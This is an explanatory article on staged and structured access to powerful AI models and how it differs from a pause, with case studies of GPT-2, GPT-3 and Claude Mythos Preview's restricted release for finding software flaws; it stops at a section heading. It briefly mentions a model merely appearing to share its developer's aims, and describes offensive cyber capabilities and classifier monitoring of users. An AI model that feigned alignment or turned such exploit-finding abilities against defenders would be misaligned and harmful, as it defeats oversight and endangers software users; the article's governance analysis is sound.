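# Staged and controlled access to powerful AI models, and how it differs from a pause

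## What staged access is and what a pause is

Staged access means releasing a new artificial-intelligence model to a limited group first, then widening the group or the functions on offer in steps. OpenAI did this with its text generator GPT-2 over nine months of 2019, and developers have since done it with far stronger systems. A pause is a stop in the development of more capable models, either for a set time or until set conditions are met. People tend to discuss the two together because both involve waiting, but staged access limits who may use an existing model, while a pause delays the creation of a stronger one. A company can do either or both.

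### From training to publication

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A long first phase on text and other data gives the model most of its abilities, and a shorter second phase teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer.

The developer's own staff usually get the model first, for everyday work, for research and for building later models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this internal use as a form of deployment, alongside external deployment to private customers or the public, so a "deployed" model may be unavailable to anyone outside the company. Outside evaluators, who are independent of the developer, may then test it for dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*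 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often have limited access, information and time. Selected customers may get the model next, followed by general release, when anyone who signs up or pays can use it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Some developers then publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model. The order varies, the steps overlap, and developers can work on a successor throughout.

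### The release gradient and structured access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system. The next levels are gradual or staged release, hosted access through a simple interface on the developer's servers, and API access, which can offer extra functions such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). The last two are downloadable models and fully open ones, which include training data and code as well as weights. Outsiders can audit and study a more open model more easily, but the developer can do less about misuse.

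Unlike the other five positions on this list, which describe where a model stands at a given moment, staged release is a movement between positions. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2 began as a staged release and would now count as downloadable. The time between stages is meant for studying possible harms and watching what malicious users do, which Solaiman expects to take weeks, months or sometimes years. The plan can fail during that time. In 2022 Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

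A model can also be officially available but out of reach in practice. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. By contrast, people with no technical training, including malicious ones, can use a closed model through a good chat interface.

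The difference between hosting a model and handing over its weights matters more for staged access than any other step, and Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gives the fullest account of it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file containing the weights and lets people use the model under controls they cannot remove. The developer can monitor what people ask of the model, cap the number of queries, set different rules for different users and purposes, shut out those who break the rules, and withdraw a function that turns out to be harmful. A developer that has handed over the weights can do almost none of this. Recipients can pass the file on, and they can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. Shevlane therefore pairs controls on use with controls on modification and copying, because users could otherwise train the restrictions away.

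Sharing only part of the file does not reliably combine the benefits of open release and controlled access. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot prone to offensive replies. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and got everything. Shevlane excludes GPT-2 from structured access on similar grounds, because OpenAI published smaller versions first and had no control over what people did with them. Staged release and structured access can occur together, but GPT-2 had only the first, and a hosted service open to every paying customer from its first day has only the second.

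In the chapter, Shevlane raises the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers, and gives two replies. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. The second is that open publication leaves each user free to use the technology but gives no one a say in how others use it. The second reply seems right, but the first relies on institutions that somebody would have to build. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still treats both the gradient and structured access as decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers.

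### What a stage can restrict

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) observed in the forum post *Staged release* that the term "staged release" had lost the fairly exact meaning it had for GPT-2. According to the post, it might now mean releasing a weaker version first, releasing to a small number of users first, or releasing without some functions, such as fine-tuning and plugins.

Restricting a model's strength is the crudest of these options because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, as Shevlane notes of GPT-2, so the public loses the harmless abilities along with the risky ones. Restricting users leaves the model's abilities intact, but the protection then depends on whom the developer lets in. Restricting functions can be much more precise, though it works reliably only while the developer hosts the model. Developers can also restrict users and functions together. Trusted access is a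 standing arrangement that does this by giving verified users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety measures listed as examples in its *Safety & Security Chapter* include staging access, whether by limiting API access to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, or keeping the weights off the internet at first.

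### Release delay, pause and moratorium

A release delay withholds a finished model from some or all outside users. Staged access always involves a release delay for everyone outside the first group. A pause instead stops a developer from making more capable models, and a moratorium is a pause that binds all or most developers. People often use these terms more loosely. The 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months called for a "pause", which would be a moratorium under these definitions.

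Companies' own safety policies make the distinction too. The research organisation METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only the first kind of condition, and Magic and NVIDIA had only the second. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has both. Under its policy, it restricts deployment if it cannot put the necessary protections against misuse in place, and pauses further development if it cannot secure the model to the necessary level, since restricting who can use a model does not prevent its theft. METR adds that some faults, such as a model merely appearing to share its developer's aims, may be detectable and correctable only during training, which is another reason to have conditions for halting development itself.

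*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme that falls between one company's pause and a moratorium. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops further work on it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and reduce the danger. According to Lawfare's summary, work resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds.

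*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the words differently again. It separates a short-term pause of months to years from a long-term moratorium that could last decades, and governments would use the pause to prepare the moratorium. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours stopping frontier development worldwide. Its "Halt" could cover both phases of training, as well as deployment, which is much more than the 2023 letter asked for.

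The table takes a developer that has just finished a model and shows what carries on under each measure.

| Activity | General release | Staged access | Release delay | One company's pause | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a successor | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops there, continues at rivals | Stops at all or most developers |
| Internal use | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues, unless the company limits it too | Depends on the terms |
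| Outside testing | Continues | Continues | Can continue | Can continue | Can continue |
| Use by selected customers | Continues | Continues for the chosen group | Only if the delay exempts them | Continues for finished models | Depends on the terms |
| General release | Continues | Waits | Waits | Continues for finished models | Depends on the terms |
| Published weights | Developer's choice | Wait, sometimes for good | Wait | Developer's choice | New ones depend on the terms; copies already out keep running |

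A company that pauses can therefore still sell, or even launch, models it has already built. Staged access or a release delay leaves the first two rows unchanged, and the developer may use the model it is withholding to help build the next one.

Some people see it as a merit that staged access does not slow development. The forum post *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* (2026) suggests that all the major laboratories routinely run early-access programmes like Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations to find software flaws. The post lists the fact that the plan "doesn't slow down frontier development" as an advantage and a reason to expect laboratories to accept it. It also says that the plan addresses ordinary harms from present models and would not stop superintelligence. For anyone whose main worry is the next model, the plan offers little direct benefit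 beyond better information and perhaps some political momentum.

### What the waiting time is for

Training continues under staged access, so the case for staging depends on what people do before general release. Advocates name four uses for that time. The first is finding faults while few people can encounter them. The second is learning from real use. Microsoft's policy, in METR's compilation, provides for sharing a model with trusted users to understand how it performs in practice. The third is testing safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that block or limit dangerous uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends gradual access before a model's weights are released, because the developer can still adjust its safeguards then. The fourth is preparing defenders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)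 quotes Meta describing this as "staged release to prepare the external ecosystem". Defenders benefit from the head start, which is the time between the chosen group's first access to a capability and its availability to everyone, including attackers.

The right first users depend on the purpose of staged access. To prepare defenders, a developer has to choose the people who maintain important software and give them enough of a head start to repair it. To test safeguards, it needs people who will try hard to break them. Trusted customers with work to do mostly won't try, so a trial among them that turns up no problems is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold against hostile users.

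The choice of users also drew the sharpest criticism of the Glasswing proposal. A commenter argued that "trustworthy" would in practice mean connected to established organisations, so access would go to those who already have power and give them more. The commenter also argued that vetting would stop obvious cranks, who rarely succeed anyway, while competent attackers would work to pass the checks and busy defenders would not bother. The author replied that watching a few dozen organisations is far easier than watching the whole public, and that two or three months of exclusive access is not much of an advantage. The commenter thought a few months was a significant part of a model's commercial life, and granted that the worry would shrink if everyone else eventually got the same model, but expected that they would not.

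### A doubt from 2024

Stein-Perlman doubted that staging mattered much, because few releases at the time advanced the frontier substantially and small advances hardly need smoothing. A developer that tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities, left a margin for error, and monitored use well would gain little by also staging access. But Stein-Perlman's impression was that no laboratory did all of this very well, so staging still had some value as a backstop. Stein-Perlman tentatively asked developers to launch frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan and act), and to give deeper access only to trusted users, or to so few untrusted ones that the developer can monitor them closely.

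One commenter accepted the point about small advances only if the model also has no unpatched weakness that somewhat broader testing would expose. The same commenter thought the other deciding issue was whether the weights are published, because staging at least rules out publishing them on the first day. Another commenter pointed out that customers normally decide for themselves whether to build scaffolding, but thought a developer could probably, with some difficulty, stop them from building powerful scaffolding.

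Stein-Perlman's doubt was about the models of April 2024, and Stein-Perlman added that staging would matter more once "smallish advances in capabilities could enable catastrophic misuse". By that reasoning, the value of staging depends on how dangerous the next advance is, and a developer has to judge that before the public has tried the model.

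## GPT-2 and GPT-3: the first staged releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had been trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue a short prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable, but the model sometimes described fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model with the announcement, but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code.

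OpenAI said it withheld the full GPT-2 model because people could use a large language model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some other researchers could build the same thing. It expected withholding the model to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

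### Four sizes in nine months

In February, OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the rest of GPT-2 and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the phrase "staged release" in May. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance, although by November OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". Solaiman later defined staged release as taking place over a predetermined period, but OpenAI decided GPT-2's timetable as it went along. In August, it still thought it might change its plans for the largest model because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the version it was then releasing.

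| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published or shared alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a baseline for detecting them; the two larger models, for partners only |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report and a template legal agreement for sharing models |
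| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detection model |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those figures.)

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much demand there was for good uses, what misuse it could see or infer, and how soon others would publish something similar. It thought many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version. So from the second stage onwards, rivals' progress was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing more.

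### What the partner studies found

Four institutions studied the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full one. Cornell University studied how readily people believe AI-generated disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on a specialised subject.

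In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in the Cornell research judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the samples to imitate a disinformation operation, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

A further experiment compared the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers recruited readers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first round, on 24 July 2019, one group of 125 people read a *New York Times* story about North Korea, and three groups of the same size read GPT-2 texts that began from two-sentence prompts. OpenAI gave the average credibility scores, out of ten, as 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model,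 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. It treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

The researchers surveyed readers about the three sizes on three different dates, so a gap of 0.19 could well be chance, which if anything supports OpenAI's reading. But the score measures whether a reader believes one article, and in February OpenAI had worried about volume. A larger model that produces usable text more often would save a propagandist work even if its best articles were no more convincing.

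The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and generated synthetic propaganda for each. They showed that extremists could do this, but did not show that any had. Detection software had low accuracy on these texts, though it could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. It caught about 95% of text from the largest version. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, because people still write most text. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would produce 50,000 false positives for every million of them. OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and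 expected the problem to get worse. It published the detector to help researchers, while acknowledging that this would also help people trying to avoid detection.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. It had come across people discussing GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because until then the public had had at most a model half the size of the full one, and OpenAI could not see how people used the model once they had downloaded it.

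Nobody had solved the problem of detecting machine-generated text when OpenAI published the full GPT-2 weights. OpenAI ended the restricted period because the additional danger looked small and other developers had released larger models since August. It said it had continued the staged release after those models appeared to give the field a complete test case.

### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

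Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a day after the announcement that academic researchers' reaction to the decision was largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back to get media coverage. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, publicly accused OpenAI of seeking coverage, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company was worried about impersonation and fake news. The Next Web found that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, which is why so many alarming headlines appeared on the same day.

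Zachary Lipton (2019), writing on the blog *Approximately Correct*, thought both sides might be partly right, because OpenAI might be sincere in its concern but also had a history of using its blog to win outsized attention for immature work. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had already explained itself, Lipton replied that trying to address an objection is not the same as answering it convincingly, and that a publicity stunt is a poor way to begin a serious discussion.

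Publicity does not fully explain the episode, though the coverage looks exaggerated now, given how little misuse OpenAI found. A company that wanted only headlines did not need to share its unreleased models with four research institutions, or to publish findings that left its own problem unsolved, such as the 95% detection rate.

A second complaint was that withholding the model blocked research. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) argued that researchers make fast progress because they can build on each other's code and models, and that they need to be able to check each other's claims. Zhang also thought secrecy was the wrong defence, because people would learn to distrust generated text as they had learned to distrust photographs once everyone knew about Photoshop. If OpenAI thought a delay necessary, Zhang wanted it to commit to a release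 date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, challenged the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

OpenAI responded by giving outsiders the smaller models, large sets of sample outputs and, for a few, partner access. By August, people had used the smaller versions to build a public demonstration website and a tool that completes programmers' code. GPT-2's staged release therefore affected research mainly through a nine-month delay, which mattered most to anyone who needed the largest model and was not a partner. But Zhang's larger fear, that AI research would turn from an open system into a closed one, looks better founded because OpenAI later kept GPT-3's weights instead of releasing them in stages as it had with GPT-2.

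The third objection was that others would soon build the same model. Lipton expected any of dozens of laboratories to produce this sort of advance within a month or two, and was nearly right about their ability to do so. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI revealed GROVER, a similar model, in May. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

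Yet by August nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size. GROVER's developers and the start-up AI21 Labs held back the larger versions of their text generators, and the software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2. Connor Leahy, working independently, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter replica but chose not to publish it. Leahy wrote in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019) that the replica would have had less impact than the original but probably still some.

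OpenAI had said in February that it hoped to slow replication for a while, and it got at least six months because other people agreed to wait. The restriction did little to stop any group with the money and skill to train its own model, and a single such group could end the delay by publishing. Several larger models came out between August and November.

### GPT-3 and the waiting list

OpenAI continued to work on stronger models while it held GPT-2 back. In its February announcement, it argued that controlling research in this area would slow AI progress as a whole, and it invited readers to apply for jobs working on "cutting-edge language models". OpenAI gave the first outside users access to GPT-3 in June 2020, seven months after the last GPT-2 release, and work on it very likely overlapped with GPT-2's later release stages. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described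 GPT-3 as far more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had at first seen GPT-3 as a model for its own research, and so had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. Releasing the model cautiously could limit the effects of that choice but could not reverse it.

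OpenAI released GPT-3 through a private beta of an API, open only to people it had approved. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the beta would be free and last two months. Early users included the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet, Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the weights: the API would bring in money for research, smaller companies could not run such large models themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

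Even after a customer had been given access, OpenAI reviewed each application before it could launch. It asked whether it supported the intended use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. According to Shevlane, OpenAI generally allowed applications that extracted keywords from a passage, forbade spam, and judged social-media posts case by case. It did not want customers to build a chatbot that would talk about anything, but it would probably approve one that answered only mathematics questions.

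The two months turned into seventeen. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, and said it had received tens of thousands of applications for API access. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, which together produced 4.5 billion words a day. Access was still officially restricted because OpenAI controlled who could build with the model, but the public could already use it through those developers' products.

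Academic access was much tighter. Tens of thousands of people had applied to the research programme by September 2020, and OpenAI had started with very few, giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list and let developers in supported countries sign up directly. It credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. It continued to monitor use and review applications, and it banned some content outright, such as adult material, because its filters could not reliably separate acceptable from harmful cases. Developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia still had no access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

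### What changed when OpenAI kept the model on its servers

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each time publishing a larger version of the model that it could not take back. The first GPT-3 users already had access to the full model, and each later stage gave access to more people. Even after the last stage, in November 2021, OpenAI could revoke a developer's access.

OpenAI could also monitor how people used GPT-3, and by March 2022 it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, often for purposes it had not expected or had expected to be less common. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it found spam promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of generated text because earlier propagandists wrote long articles by hand. A trial with a small number of customers then showed that the cap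 made little difference to rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger. The GPT-2 partner studies could hardly have produced findings like these, because they tested how people could use a model without monitoring actual use.

OpenAI and Microsoft later found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations, and disrupted them by withdrawing their access. OpenAI argued in 2024 that it could not have done this if the weights had been public.

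However, almost all the evidence from GPT-3 comes from OpenAI, and "hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret without knowing how many the company missed. In March 2022 it was still exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. Outside researchers were also in a weaker position than with GPT-2, which they could eventually download and test as they liked. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets it. OpenAI itself chose who could use GPT-3 while also selling the product.

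OpenAI's commercial interests sometimes favoured releasing a model openly. In October 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about releasing a model with roughly GPT-3's abilities that people could run on their own computers, and wanted to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that the release would help discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models, and would make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email came out in a 2026 court case and is reproduced in Willison (2026).

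## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given to selected organisations to find software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations hosted access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable tool. Anthropic chose these organisations for the software they maintain and allowed them to use the model only for security work, whereas OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to developers for many kinds of products.

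### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that nobody has discovered before, so it has no fix. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find zero-days and write exploits for them in every major operating system and web browser. They tested the model for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangerous abilities of the company's models. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

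The standard tests had become too easy to be very informative, as the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) show. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles Anthropic ran in all ten attempts. In CyberGym, a model is given a rough description of a known flaw in real open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview did so at the first attempt for 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

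The improvement over Opus 4.6 was much larger in writing exploits. Anthropic ran 250 trials in which Mythos Preview had to turn a crash in the Firefox 147 browser into an exploit. The trials used 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Carlini and colleagues counted 181 full successes and 29 partial ones. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

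This test was easier than a real attack because it left out the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Nearly all the successes came from the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it could use four separate flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

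In outside tests, an early version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The British government's testers also found it an improvement over earlier models. But it failed in a simulation of an industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks had no active defenders. Anthropic concluded that the model could carry out a complete attack without help on at least a small company with weak security, but this is little evidence of how it would perform against well-defended targets.

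The searches were also cheap. The red team ran its search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. This turned up the oldest flaw the team described, which had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash machines remotely, but OpenBSD's developers have since repaired it.

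### Why Anthropic withheld it

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons for the limited release. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at repairing software. Anthropic therefore could not easily remove this skill and release the rest of the model. It could only put safeguards around the whole model, and its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards.

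Limiting who could use the model made up for the missing safeguards. Anthropic monitored its partners with classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests. These flagged three kinds of work: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; work that has some legitimate purpose but could do great harm, such as developing exploits; and everyday security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not block any of it, because the partners needed to do much of it. In generally available models, it planned to block all work of the first kind and most exploit development. It intended to try the new safeguards on a weaker Opus model first.

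Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model from the public. It could therefore have reversed that decision without breaking the policy. Its formal assessment under the policy was that catastrophic risks remained low, and its own staff had been using the model since February.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 5 May that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models six to twelve months behind, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. He thought defenders had "roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities".

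### Project Glasswing

The programme through which Anthropic shared the model is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides the company itself:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services
- Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, which make devices, chips and network equipment
- CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products
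- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software

Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted all of them to defensive cybersecurity.

Partners paid $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches on the scale of the one in OpenBSD, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners could use the credits to write fixes as well as to find flaws, but the donations were still small compared with the credits, given how much of the later work fell to open-source maintainers.

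In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. The White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried that more users would mean more misuse, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many without slowing the government's use of the model, which had already begun at the National Security Agency.

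The expansion went ahead on 2 June and was about twice as large. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. They included operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few members in the first group. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access.

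A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, and gave the existing partners a new version called Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The partners therefore had access to Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could use a similar model.

### From scan to disclosure

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. It has described this five-step process in much more detail than its partners have described their own work.

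The red team put a project's source code and a running copy of the program on an isolated computer, and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, starting with the most promising. Each read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them. A final copy reviewed each report and threw out trivial ones.

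Specialists at one of six independent security firms, or sometimes Anthropic's own staff, confirmed the flaw by reproducing it and judged for themselves how serious it was.

Anthropic checked whether a fix already existed, then sent the software's maintainers a detailed report. Some maintainers asked for findings without waiting for this check, and by 22 May Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unchecked reports.

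**Patch.** The maintainers designed a repair, called a patch, and published it. A high- or critical-severity flaw took them two weeks on average.

Anthropic follows the industry's usual convention for disclosing software flaws. The finder publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. The delay after a patch gives users time to install it.

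By late May, one flaw had gone through most of these steps. It was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use to check that they are connected to the right website or service. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that this check relies on, so a fake bank website would have looked genuine to a visitor. wolfSSL's maintainers patched the flaw, and it received a public identification number, but Anthropic held back its technical analysis for some weeks.

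### How many flaws were real, and how many got fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. The six security firms assessed the open-source findings but not these, and Anthropic described no independent check of the partners' total. It said that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. The internet company Cloudflare reported finding 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired.

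The open-source figures are more informative because Anthropic published a number for each step.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some without checking) | 530 |
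| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, a good rate for any search method. The model was less reliable about severity, since people agreed that a finding was high or critical in only 62% of cases. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that human checkers gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% of 198 reports, but that smaller sample now seems to have overstated the model's reliability. If the partners' 10,000 findings were counted using the model's own ratings, and people agreed with the same proportion, about 6,200 would remain. However, the partners may well have done some checking before they counted.

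By that date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic offered three explanations for so few patches: most reports were still well within the 90-day period, its count probably missed some patches that maintainers had not announced, and maintainers had more work than they could handle.

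The first explanation has weakened with time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by the end of November, of which 629 had been patched. If those are flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, as the May figures were, the patched share doubled in six months, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

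VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker account. The security company counted 37,966 entries in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the entries had appeared since September, with only 15 new fixes in that time. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported the figure of 217 to a wider readership.

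The ledger probably understates repairs. In September VulnCheck itself pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings, about twice as many as the ledger. At that time Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of its findings to maintainers. So 217 out of 37,966 is a fair measure of how far the search for flaws had outpaced the rest of the process, but a poor measure of how maintainers responded. Delay also has a drawback, since 18 of the findings that Anthropic had revealed by September already had a patch before it reported them.

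The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that hardly any of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. The red team had tried to meet this objection in advance. For some unpublished flaws, it printed a cryptographic fingerprint of the document describing each one, so that readers could later confirm that the document existed in April. Readers can't judge the quality of the findings from the fingerprints, so they have to wait until the documents are disclosed.

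### Why finding outran fixing

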